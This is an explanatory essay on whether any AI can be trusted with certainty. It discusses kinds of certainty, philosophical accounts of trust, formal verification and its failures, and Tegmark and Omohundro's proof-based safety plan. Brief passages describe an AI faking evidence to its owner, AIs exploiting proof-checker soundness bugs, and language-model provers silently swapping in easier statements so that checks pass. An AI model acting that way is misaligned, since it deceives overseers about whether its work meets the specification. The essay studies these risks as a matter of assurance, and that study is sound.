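# Can anyone be certain enough of an AI to trust it fully? Proof, physical law and testing as grounds for confidence

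## What certainty and full trust mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. One open question is what evidence people should have before letting a powerful system act unsupervised. Some researchers want certainty. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for instance, call for mathematical proof that a system is safe. Others answer that nobody has ever been certain of any agent, human or artificial, and that people have always had to act without certainty. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what a proof about software establishes, and partly about words, because "certain" and "trust" each have several meanings.

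Suppose a company's owner wants an AI to run a biology laboratory unsupervised, choosing experiments, ordering materials and operating the equipment. Before she hands over control, she wants to be certain that it will never make a pathogen, a microbe or virus that causes disease. Under her rule, the certainty-based standard, people may fully trust an agent only if it is certain that the agent will not do a specified harm. Whether any AI could meet this standard depends on what she means by it.

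### Three kinds of certainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Certainty* separates psychological, epistemic and moral certainty.

Psychological certainty is complete conviction. The owner has it if, after watching the AI behave well for a year, she can no longer take seriously the thought that it might do harm. This certainty is a state of mind, and a persuasive salesperson could produce it as easily as good evidence could.

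Epistemic certainty is the highest possible degree of justification for a belief. It often comes with conviction, but not always. An AI's owner could have a flawless argument that the AI is safe and still doubt that it is safe, because she does not realise how good the argument is.

Moral certainty concerns the conduct of life in general, not just morality. In the Latin text of his *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes applied the term to things that have "sufficient certainty for application to ordinary life", even though they remain uncertain in relation to God's absolute power. The French text describes matters that people never normally doubt, though they know that these may be false. The Latin wording makes moral certainty look like a lower grade of epistemic certainty. Under the French wording, however, a person can be morally certain of something false, so the term fits a belief that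 is highly rational to hold but falls short of knowledge.

The owner is already morally certain of many things, such as that the floor will hold and that a bottle labelled saline contains saline. If she wanted only moral certainty about the AI, her standard would be no stricter than the one she applies to everything else in the building. The standard adds something only if it requires epistemic certainty. However, Descartes described moral certainty as certainty sufficient for ordinary life, and an outbreak of disease is not ordinary. The degree of certainty that suffices for a floor may not suffice for a pathogen, so moral certainty can itself be demanding when the stakes are high.

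### Why the grounds must be certain too

Epistemic certainty is hard to define. One old idea is that a belief is certain when its holder cannot doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the holder has no good reasons for being unable to doubt the belief, her certainty is only psychological. If she does have good reasons, those reasons make the belief certain, and her inability to doubt it adds nothing.

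Another definition of certainty, as belief that could not have been false, fails for mathematics. A true statement of arithmetic could not have been false, so anyone who guessed it would count as certain of it. This matters for software because many claims about what a program computes are mathematical claims of this kind.

Defining certainty as the best justification anyone has also does not help, because if everyone's evidence about complex AI systems were poor, the least poor evidence would count as certainty.

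Probability gives a better definition. Write p for the belief and j for the grounds on which someone holds it. The person is certain that p when

P(p | j) = 1,

that is, when the probability of the belief, given the grounds, is 1. In the laboratory, p is "the AI will never make a pathogen". The grounds j might be that the installed software is the software that the engineers examined, that the equipment works as its manual describes, and that nobody tampers with either.

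This definition has a serious problem. The grounds can make p certain only if they are certain themselves, so P(j) must also equal 1. But then j needs grounds of its own, which need further grounds, and so on in an endless regress. According to the encyclopedia entry, the only way to stop the regress is to allow that some beliefs have a probability of 1 intrinsically, with no support from anything else, and it is difficult to see how that is possible.

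Simple arithmetic tells the owner where she stands if she stops the regress early. By the rules of probability,

P(p) = P(p | j) × P(j) + P(p | not j) × P(not j).

Suppose the argument from j to p is perfect, so that P(p | j) = 1, but she is only 99% sure of j. Then the argument guarantees only that P(p) is at least 0.99. How much higher P(p) is depends on what the AI would do if j were false, which the argument doesn't cover.

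The philosopher Peter Klein set an even harder test. On his definition, a belief is absolutely certain only if no true proposition would weaken its justification, even slightly, once the believer learned it. The owner would fail this test if one sensor in the building had an undiscovered fault relevant to safety, even if her evidence were as good as she could make it.

Difficulties like these are one reason why many philosophers accept fallibilism, the view that knowledge does not need certainty. A fallibilist holds that someone can know that p on grounds j even though P(p | j) is less than 1. The view is attractive because it grants the sceptic that perhaps few or none of our beliefs are certain, without accepting that they are therefore worthless. Klein argues instead that knowledge does require certainty and that people can have it. If the fallibilists are right, the owner may truthfully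 claim to know that the AI will not make a pathogen, even if she cannot claim to be certain of it.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence counts as justified confidence when the available evidence supports it. Certainty is a credence of 1, and on this scale 0.99999 can look close to it.

The closeness comes from the choice of scale. A probability P can also be written as odds, P/(1 − P), so 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds is the log-odds in decibels (dB).

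| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 dB |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9.5 dB |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 20 dB |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 40 dB |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | 50 dB |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Log-odds are useful because they measure how much evidence it takes to get from one credence to another. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, a person multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. Suppose a safety test result is 100 times more probable from a safe AI than from an unsafe one. That result adds 20 dB and takes the owner from even odds to 100 to 1, a credence of about 0.99. A second test, equally strong and independent of the first, takes her to 10,000 to 1. No finite number of such results would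 bring her to a credence of 1, because that corresponds to infinite log-odds and would take infinitely strong evidence.

If she did arrive there, she could never leave. Bayes's rule in its usual form is

P(p | e) = P(e | p) × P(p) / P(e),

where e is some new piece of evidence. When P(p) is 1, P(e | p) equals P(e), and the right-hand side comes to 1 whatever e may be. If P(e) is 0, the rule divides by zero and gives no answer at all. Imagine that the owner has a credence of 1 in the AI's harmlessness, opens a freezer, and finds a vial that tests positive for a dangerous virus. She has to conclude that the test is faulty or that somebody else put the vial there. No alarm could ever change her mind, so she might as well switch the alarms off.

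In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who objects to being in this position because he does not like the idea of never being able to change his mind. Yudkowsky adds an argument from calibration, which means that statements held with 99% confidence should turn out true 99 times in 100. Someone who is 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 is therefore claiming that she could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and with about one error. Yudkowsky thinks this may be achievable for 2 + 2 = 4, but doubts that it is for "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999% confidence, she would need to make a million such statements with about one error, which would take about a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

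The calibration argument assumes that thousands of equally secure statements exist, but few statements may be as secure as the simplest truths. The argument gives good reason to be suspicious of credences very close to 1, but it does not prove that a credence of 1 is always a mistake.

A claim can be exactly true even if our credence in it is below 1. Yudkowsky uses the speed of light as his example. It may be that no particle anywhere has ever exceeded the limit, even though physicists are less than absolutely sure of this. Similarly, it may be exactly true that the AI will never make a pathogen, but the owner still has to work out what she is entitled to believe about it. She can make a decision without settling the matter. Complete certainty that one option is better would be enough to justify choosing it, but she doesn't need that much certainty.

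Probability theory seems to contradict the suggestion that nothing deserves a probability of 1. In the standard theory, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, so a statement that is true in every outcome, such as "the AI will make a pathogen or it will not", has a probability of exactly 1. Without 0 and 1, the theory loses this result and the routine step of adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases. Some comments on *Infinite Certainty* raise a similar objection based on the law of non-contradiction, the principle that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. One commenter argues that probability theory depends on this law, so it makes little sense to express doubt about the law as a probability.

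The objection is correct about the theory, but it does little to help the owner. Somebody still has to recognise that a formula is a logical truth, and both people and machines can get that wrong when the formula is long. Besides, "the AI will never make a pathogen" is not a logical truth, but a claim about reagents, robots and freezers that could be false. Logic can supply at most the conditional "if j, then p". That conditional may well deserve a probability of 1, but the owner still has to establish j, so the regress continues.

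### Trust and reliance

People speak of trusting ladders and lifts as well as friends. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from other kinds of reliance. To trust people, she argued, is to rely on their goodwill, but one can also rely on their habits, their fears or their interest in making a profit. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers who no longer trust their fellow shoppers may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier's best-known example is Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or let them down.

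Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* sets out several theories. For Baier, trust also requires goodwill. For Katherine Hawley, it requires the belief that the other person has a commitment and will act in accordance with it. Risk-assessment views require nothing extra, because they define trusting someone as judging the risk of relying on them to be low. The owner can trust the AI without further assumptions only on a risk-assessment view. On the other theories, she would have to attribute goodwill or a commitment to the AI, and evidence that it makes no pathogens does not establish that it has either.

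She can do without them, because reliance is enough for her purposes. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, without attributing goodwill or commitment to it. Reliance does not require certainty either. Richard Holton, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, describes relying on an event as planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do despite having doubts.

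The word "fully" also needs a limit. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with some particular thing. People rarely trust anyone with everything, and the owner might trust the AI with her reagents but not with her bank account. Trust in Baier's sense also gives the trusted party some discretion, but only within the task. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded it, even if she meant well. Full trust in the laboratory, then, means that the AI decides for itself which experiments to run and nobody checks whether one of them will produce a pathogen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists it as an open question whether a person who monitors someone beyond a certain point still trusts them at all.

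The certainty-based standard faces a difficulty, because trust is usually thought to exclude certainty. The sociologist Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, described confidence in another person as a hypothesis about future conduct that is sure enough to act on, and so as something between knowing and not knowing. On his account, trust needs some knowledge of the other person as a basis, but complete knowledge would make it unnecessary. Later philosophers have mostly agreed. Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a collection on trust and the theory of knowledge, observes that writers disagree about how much confidence trust requires but tend to agree that it excludes certainty.

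If Simmel is right, an owner who met the certainty-based standard would not need to trust the AI. She would rely on it as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walks to tell the time, though with more certainty. The standard would then replace trust with knowledge, so it could not be an account of when trust is appropriate.

Simmel also allowed for a faith in a person that exists before any evidence and can survive proof that the person is unworthy. Möllering's *The Nature of Trust* (2001) gives a central place to a related "further element" in Simmel's work, treating it as the leap from people's grounds for trust to actual trust. The faith Simmel described could coexist with certainty because it does not depend on evidence, but for the same reason it is not a sound basis for deciding who should run a laboratory.

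A better reply to Simmel is that people can trust on conclusive grounds. His remark concerns the need for trust, and people do many things they don't need to do. If a woman has conclusive evidence that her business partner is honest, it would be strange to tell her that she therefore does not trust him. An example from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, which Dormandy recounts, also supports this view. You accept a friend's invitation to dinner, and he later learns that you have had a competing invitation. When you arrive, he is pleasantly surprised. You have cause to be dismayed, because his surprise shows that he did not believe you would come, and so did not trust you. If firmer belief makes for fuller trust, it would be odd for trust to disappear when belief becomes certainty.

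Dormandy distinguishes expecting that someone will do something, which is a prediction, from expecting it of them, which means holding them to a norm. This helps explain how trust could survive certainty. The woman with conclusive evidence can be certain what her partner will do, but she can still hold him to the norm and be grateful when he keeps to it.

This reply shows that certainty and trust are compatible. It gives less support to the idea that certainty makes trust appropriate, because on this account the norm is much of what makes it appropriate. In the laboratory, the owner can leave the dispute open. She needs to know how far she may rely on the AI, and that depends on the justification for p.

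### Three strengths of the standard

The statement "it is certain that the AI will not make a pathogen" could be a claim about logic, physics or probability.

Logical certainty means that the conclusion follows from its premises by the rules of logic, so it cannot be false if they are true. This is slightly stronger than P(p | j) = 1. If someone picks a point at random on a line, the probability of missing the exact midpoint is 1, yet the midpoint remains a possible result. Engineers pursue logical certainty through formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the proof to hold for the real system.

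In the laboratory, the specification would have to define "pathogen". If it used a list of known genetic sequences, an AI that made a new virus would comply with the specification and still endanger the public. The trusted base, which is the engineering counterpart of j, would include the computer chips, the sensors and the description of the laboratory on which the engineers based their proof.

A harm is physically impossible if the laws of nature and the facts about a particular place together rule it out. If the building contains no biological material and nothing from which to synthesise any, the AI cannot make a virus there. This kind of assurance has a considerable advantage, because nobody has to understand the AI's software. But the owner must be right about the laws and about what the building contains, which can change because this AI orders its own materials.

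The remaining version is a failure probability below a stated bound. The owner might accept the AI if the chance that it makes a pathogen is less than one in a million per year. This resembles Descartes's moral certainty with a number attached, but the owner can no longer claim that the AI will never make a pathogen. If the chance of failure is the same small figure q every year, and the years are independent, the chance of no failure in n years is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At one in a million per year, a thousand such laboratories running for ten years would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one pathogen. A bound is therefore meaningful only for a stated period and set of operating conditions, and the owner must also allow for the chance that the argument for the bound is flawed.

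Logical certainty need not leave the owner safest, even though it sounds like the strictest of these. If she has a flawless proof but a credence of only 0.9 in its premises, the chance of a pathogen could be as high as one in ten. A well-supported bound of one in a million would be far better for her, even though it gives no certainty.

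## What a machine-checked proof establishes, and how proved software has failed

Formal verification proves a statement of the form "if j, then p", where p is the claim that the software meets its specification. How much the proof should raise our confidence in p depends on the conditions in j. A very small program can illustrate most of those conditions.

### Proving a very small program

The program takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. It returns a if a ≥ b, and otherwise it returns b.

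An engineer who wants to verify it begins with the specification. She writes r for the result and requires that, for all whole numbers a and b,

r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and either r = a or r = b.

She then needs a mathematical model of the code, because the rules of logic apply to mathematical objects and not to text files or circuits. Here the model is a function:

max(a, b) = a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise.

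The proof has two cases, which cover all possible inputs. If a ≥ b, then r = a. In this case, r ≥ a because they are equal, r ≥ b because a ≥ b, and r equals one of the inputs. If a ≥ b is false, then b > a and r = b, and the three requirements follow in the same way.

Finally, the engineer writes the argument in a formal language and gives it to a proof checker. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, that each step follows from a rule, and that the conclusion is the specification she wrote. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small checker in which an attempt with no visible goals left can still fail, because it contains a gap or proves an easier formula instead of the intended one.

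Even here, the proof has a large advantage over testing, because it covers every possible pair of a and b in just two cases. If a and b are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years to try them all.

Suppose the engineer forgets the last requirement and writes only r ≥ a and r ≥ b. The program still satisfies this specification, and the checker accepts the proof. But a program that returns |a| + |b|, which gives 7 for the inputs 3 and 4, also satisfies it. The proof for that program would be valid, so checking it would not expose the mistake. Somebody has to notice that the specification allows results that nobody wants, which is easy with two numbers but harder in the laboratory, where the specification has to define "pathogen".

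### Why a small checker can vouch for a large proof

Finding a proof means choosing at each step among many rules and many ways to apply them. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and most of them lead nowhere. A checker receives one sequence and makes twenty comparisons. No program can find a proof or a refutation for every statement, but as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, a checker only has to implement the rules correctly. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built an early proof-checking system, Automath, in 1967.

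Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s, added a safe way for users to program their own proof searches. *50 years of proof assistants* describes its design, in which theorems belong to a protected data type and only a small core program, the kernel, can create them. The kernel does so only by applying rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. A user's search program may be badly written and may fail to find a proof, but it cannot create a theorem without the kernel. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, stresses that users' code can help construct proofs without compromising their correctness.

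A person can therefore accept a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Even if the author is an AI that wants to deceive her, the checker should reject any invalid step. Most evidence about an AI system loses value if the system is trying to mislead people, but a proof, in principle, does not. This holds only if the checker has no exploitable bugs, and only for the exact statement proved.

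### The trusted base

The table lists each part of the trusted base for the program that returns the larger number, along with one fault in that part that the check would not reveal.

| Part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Specification | It requires only a result no smaller than either input |
| Proof checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid step |
| Link between model and machine | The model's numbers have no upper limit, but the computer's do |
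| Compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions | It swaps the two branches |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes a before the comparison |
| Surrounding code | It passes the wrong two numbers to the program |

The link between model and machine is the least obvious entry. Suppose the programmer had written the comparison as a − b ≥ 0 instead of a ≥ b. The two comparisons always agree for mathematical integers, so the proof still works. But a computer that stores signed integers in 32 bits cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647, and on many machines a larger result wraps round to a negative number. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the difference should be 4,000,000,000. The machine gets −294,967,296 instead, and the program returns b, the smaller number. The program fails despite a valid proof because the proof assumes integers with no size limit.

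An attacker can also make hardware fail. In the Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

Engineers can shrink the trusted base, but something else usually replaces what they remove. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs), gives the example of SampCert. This software generates the random noise that protects individuals' data in published statistics, and it comes with more than 12,000 lines of proof. The version that Amazon's cloud service runs does not pass through Lean's compiler, so a custom program that extracts the code replaces the compiler in the trusted base. Someone could prove the extractor correct too, but that proof would need its own specification and checker, so the regress of grounds would continue.

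### What testers found in proved systems

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and seL4, the core of an operating system, are the usual examples of proof applied to software of practical size. CompCert was also tested independently in 2011, when Xuejun Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to compare how different compilers handled the same code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end, which first reads the program. Random testing has exposed thousands of bugs in conventional compilers, so a clean result for the verified passes is good evidence that the proof was effective.

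Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to look for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that cooperate over a network, and its errors are hard to reproduce. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave clients incorrect results, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide.

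The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, told a system-safety mailing list that the team had searched specifically for protocol bugs during an effort of more than eight months. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, course notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too much as well as too little. For instance, it may be unclear whether a system guarantees to carry out each request at most once.

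Fonseca and colleagues contrasted the clean protocols with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. In the same mailing-list discussion, Jones (2017) objected that this was the wrong comparison, and that the proper question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is a serious one because proofs have taken so much work. Lecture slides on Verdi from the University of Washington give about 1,000 lines of implementation for one protocol and about 35,000 lines of proof, part of which was still unfinished at the time. A team that put the same effort into testing might also have removed most of its protocol bugs. But efficiency matters less to the laboratory owner than where the remaining faults are likely to be.

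HACL*, a library of cryptographic code used in Firefox and Linux, has a longer record. According to Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), 245,000 lines of verified source code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, and the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. During the library's nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified part, such as code that put bytes in the wrong order on an unusual machine. Bhargavan, who helped to build the library, warns that a proof about the source code is not an unconditional proof about the program that runs.

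His company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a newer cryptographic library that became the subject of a dispute in 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint that calls the company CE Labs, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including another byte-order error that caused decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging system. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. They included a wrong constant, a false proof about how the software converts data into bytes, and an incorrect description of multiplication in the specification, which other proofs assumed to be true. A proof that depends on a false assumption establishes nothing about the real program, even if a machine has checked it.

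Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, disputes this. Both sides have a commercial or professional interest in the answer, and Kobeissi kept revising the preprint until June. Part of the disagreement is about whether an error in a specification counts as a bug in verified code. That distinction makes no difference to someone who relies on the software, because the program can do the wrong thing either way.

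In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi also examines the tool that produces the mathematical model for libcrux. The tool translates code from the programming language Rust in 35 phases, and he identifies places where the result differs in meaning from the original. The proof is then about a slightly different program from the one people install.

AI agents built and proved another of the 2026 cases, a file-compression library called lean-zip. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original exactly, which no test suite could establish. But as with the weak specification for the larger of two numbers, a useless program could satisfy this theorem. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without making any file smaller. Lean-zip is not such a program, but the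 round-trip theorem alone doesn't show this.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A programmer gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not know the code had proofs. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many strange or malformed inputs. In more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in the code of lean-zip itself. It did find a way to crash the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified.

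It also found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To reserve space for n bytes of data, the runtime added 24 to n. When n was the largest number the machine could hold, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far more data than it had reserved space for. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault. Like the subtraction in the small program, this addition was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the machine's numbers.

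In these cases, determined searches found very few errors where the proof applied to the actual code and the specification was right. The owner should therefore focus her doubts on j, which means the specification and everything that connects the proved code to the laboratory.

### When the checker was wrong

The checker is also part of the trusted base, and for decades it looked like the safest part. In July 2026, Lean's developers had to fix two faults in their kernel within a week. Either one would have let a suitably written program get any statement approved, true or false.

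Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the earlier fault, which was fixed on 22 July. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat were already available. The procedure Lean recommends for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors was not vulnerable.

The fault fixed on 28 July was worse, because that procedure did not stop it. Ramana Kumar had used the fault to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes that Lean also reported that the disproof depended on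 no unproved axioms, so the usual warning sign was missing.

A second checker, Nanoda, which a different programmer had written in another language, also accepted it. According to Lean (2026), Nanoda had an unrelated bug, since fixed, and Kumar constructed a proof that exploited the bugs in both checkers. This limits how much confidence adding checkers can provide. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept only one in a million. That calculation is valid for accidental errors, but not when the author of the proof searches for a bug in each checker and combines them.

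*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes an analysis by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, who attributed the fault to a missing check in the program and not to the theory behind it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that users of Isabelle, another long-established proof assistant, have found bugs of this type too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short, bogus proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. That time the fault was outside the kernel, in a library function for cutting up text.

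How much such episodes should lower someone's confidence depends on whether the proof's author is trying to cheat. An accepted proof is strong evidence because an invalid one would very rarely pass. That remains true for an honest author who makes ordinary mistakes, since nobody is likely to stumble on the Collatz trick by accident. If the author is looking for a way to cheat, an invalid proof may be far more likely to pass, and acceptance then adds far fewer decibels of evidence. De Moura expects more of these incidents. Brossard quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

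De Moura submitted a fix the day the report arrived, and anyone who had kept their proofs could recheck them with the corrected program. People who had relied on a human reviewer's mistaken judgement would find it much harder to repeat the review.

### The dispute over whether programs can be proved

Some critics thought the whole enterprise was misconceived. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than through long chains of formal logic. A published proof can be wrong for years. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, that four colours suffice for any map, stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In their account, belief grows as mathematicians explain a proof to colleagues, referees read it, others restate it in their own terms, and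 people use the theorem elsewhere without running into contradictions.

They argued that proofs about programs cannot go through this process because they are too long and too dull for anyone to read or discuss with colleagues. They concluded that people must accept such proofs blindly or not at all, and that program verification is "bound to fail".

The argument is weakest when a machine checks the proof. Colleagues and referees mattered for Kempe's proof partly because they might find an invalid step, and a proof checker finds invalid steps without the lapses of attention that people have. De Millo and colleagues also held that software changes too often for proofs to keep up. Bhargavan's team addresses this by rerunning the proofs whenever someone proposes a code change.

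But the social process continues, because people still have to read, use and criticise the specification and the checker. The Collatz bug came to light because someone attacked the kernel and others studied the result. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied to the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on that letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only naive proponents held. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, thinks the paper was right to doubt that methods for toy programs would carry over smoothly to real systems, but too pessimistic, given that seL4 and CompCert exist.

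The philosopher James Fetzer made a deeper objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a causal process in a physical object. Mathematical premises alone lead only to mathematical conclusions. A conclusion about the machine also requires the premise that the machine behaves as the model describes, and only observation can support that premise. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

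The reaction was hostile. McCarthy (1989), in *The very idea of program verification*, pointed out that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct in the earliest years of computing. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson accepts that verification rests on assumptions that it does not prove. A proof about a secure system, for example, typically assumes that nobody can break the underlying encryption. Paulson argues that each assumption needs attention, but not necessarily formal verification. The same is true of applied mathematics generally. Calculating the load on a bridge from equations is useful even though engineers test the steel separately.

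Fetzer's argument therefore succeeds against the certainty-based standard, because j includes claims about chips and sensors that no deduction can establish. But it fails as a reason to abandon verification, and Paulson's reply explains why a proof is worth having even without certainty.

### When AI systems write the proofs

The main obstacle to verification used to be the labor it required. Researchers and doctoral students spent many years writing the verified code of HACL*. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, produced lean-zip with the AI coding agent Claude Code in about two months in early 2026, using about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The projects differ greatly in size and difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but proofs clearly take less work than they used to.

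*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal-methods company Galois, reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Language models now also translate ordinary mathematics into formal proofs. Bernstein (2026) cites textbook proofs that a model converted for HOL Light, a checker that has survived unusually intense audits, and observes that people who trust their checkers have been happy to let models do this.

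Their confidence in the steps is reasonable, but a model can also change the statement being proved. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes models that rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker accepts the result because the proof of the easier statement is valid. For example, a model asked to verify the program for the larger of two numbers could drop the requirement that r equal a or b without saying so, and its proof would still pass.

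A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its assumptions can never all be true together. "If a > b and b > a, the program returns the larger number" is true of every program, including one that always returns zero. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, argues that the pass rates reported for AI provers mix up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. It proposes an automated audit that tests for each.

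When proofs take little effort to produce, human work therefore shifts towards the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as good news. Hardly anyone can audit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but the theorem is short. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem.

The division of labour works well for mathematics because important theorems tend to be short, as De Millo and colleagues pointed out in 1979. They also observed that many real programs have complex specifications. A specification for the laboratory would have to say which organisms count as pathogens, what counts as making one, and which materials and equipment the AI might use. It could run to thousands of lines, and the owner could not confirm its meaning at a glance.

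She could test the specification by writing deliberately bad programs and checking that it rejects them. For example, the full specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers rejects one that returns |a| + |b|. But this catches only the failures that somebody has thought of. If an AI wrote both the specification and the proof, reading the specification carefully would be her main protection against a valid proof of the wrong property.

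## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the most ambitious plan for machine-checked proof in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful machines to run a program or carry out an action only when given a proof that it is safe. They argue that no other approach can guarantee that people keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

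### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof because an AI might be an adversary, and a clever enough one could fake the evidence its owner observes. A machine-checked proof does not depend on its author's honesty, so they would let an AI write both the code and the proof that the code is safe. The AI would never write the proof checker, which takes only about 300 lines for Metamath, a long-running system for formal mathematics.

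The plan covers both software and hardware. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a given specification. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. Provable contracts would extend this to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a drone, robot or DNA synthesiser would check each proposed action against a specification before the device carried it out. Provable meta-contracts would govern changes to the other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

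Tegmark and Omohundro apply the plan to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a lethal virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design program would not produce a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make the DNA without one, and the drones would not take off. For the owner of the biology laboratory, the synthesiser matters most, because it could stop a pathogen even if she had completely misjudged her AI. But the checks are not independent, because the design program and the synthesiser would both need a specification of "safe for humans", and one error in it could make both fail.

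Neural networks have a limited role in the plan. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro think that the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They would use neural networks to discover good methods and then convert those methods into ordinary code. Either the network would write the code itself, or another AI would extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internals produce its behaviour. They admit that a network may need AGI-level ability to write down everything it has learned, in which case networks might become able to write the code too late.

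Their forecast that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs has held up well, as the two-month construction of lean-zip shows. But faster proofs do not remove the need to convert what the network has learned into code whose properties can be proved, and the ability to recognise a dangerous experiment may not reduce to readable code.

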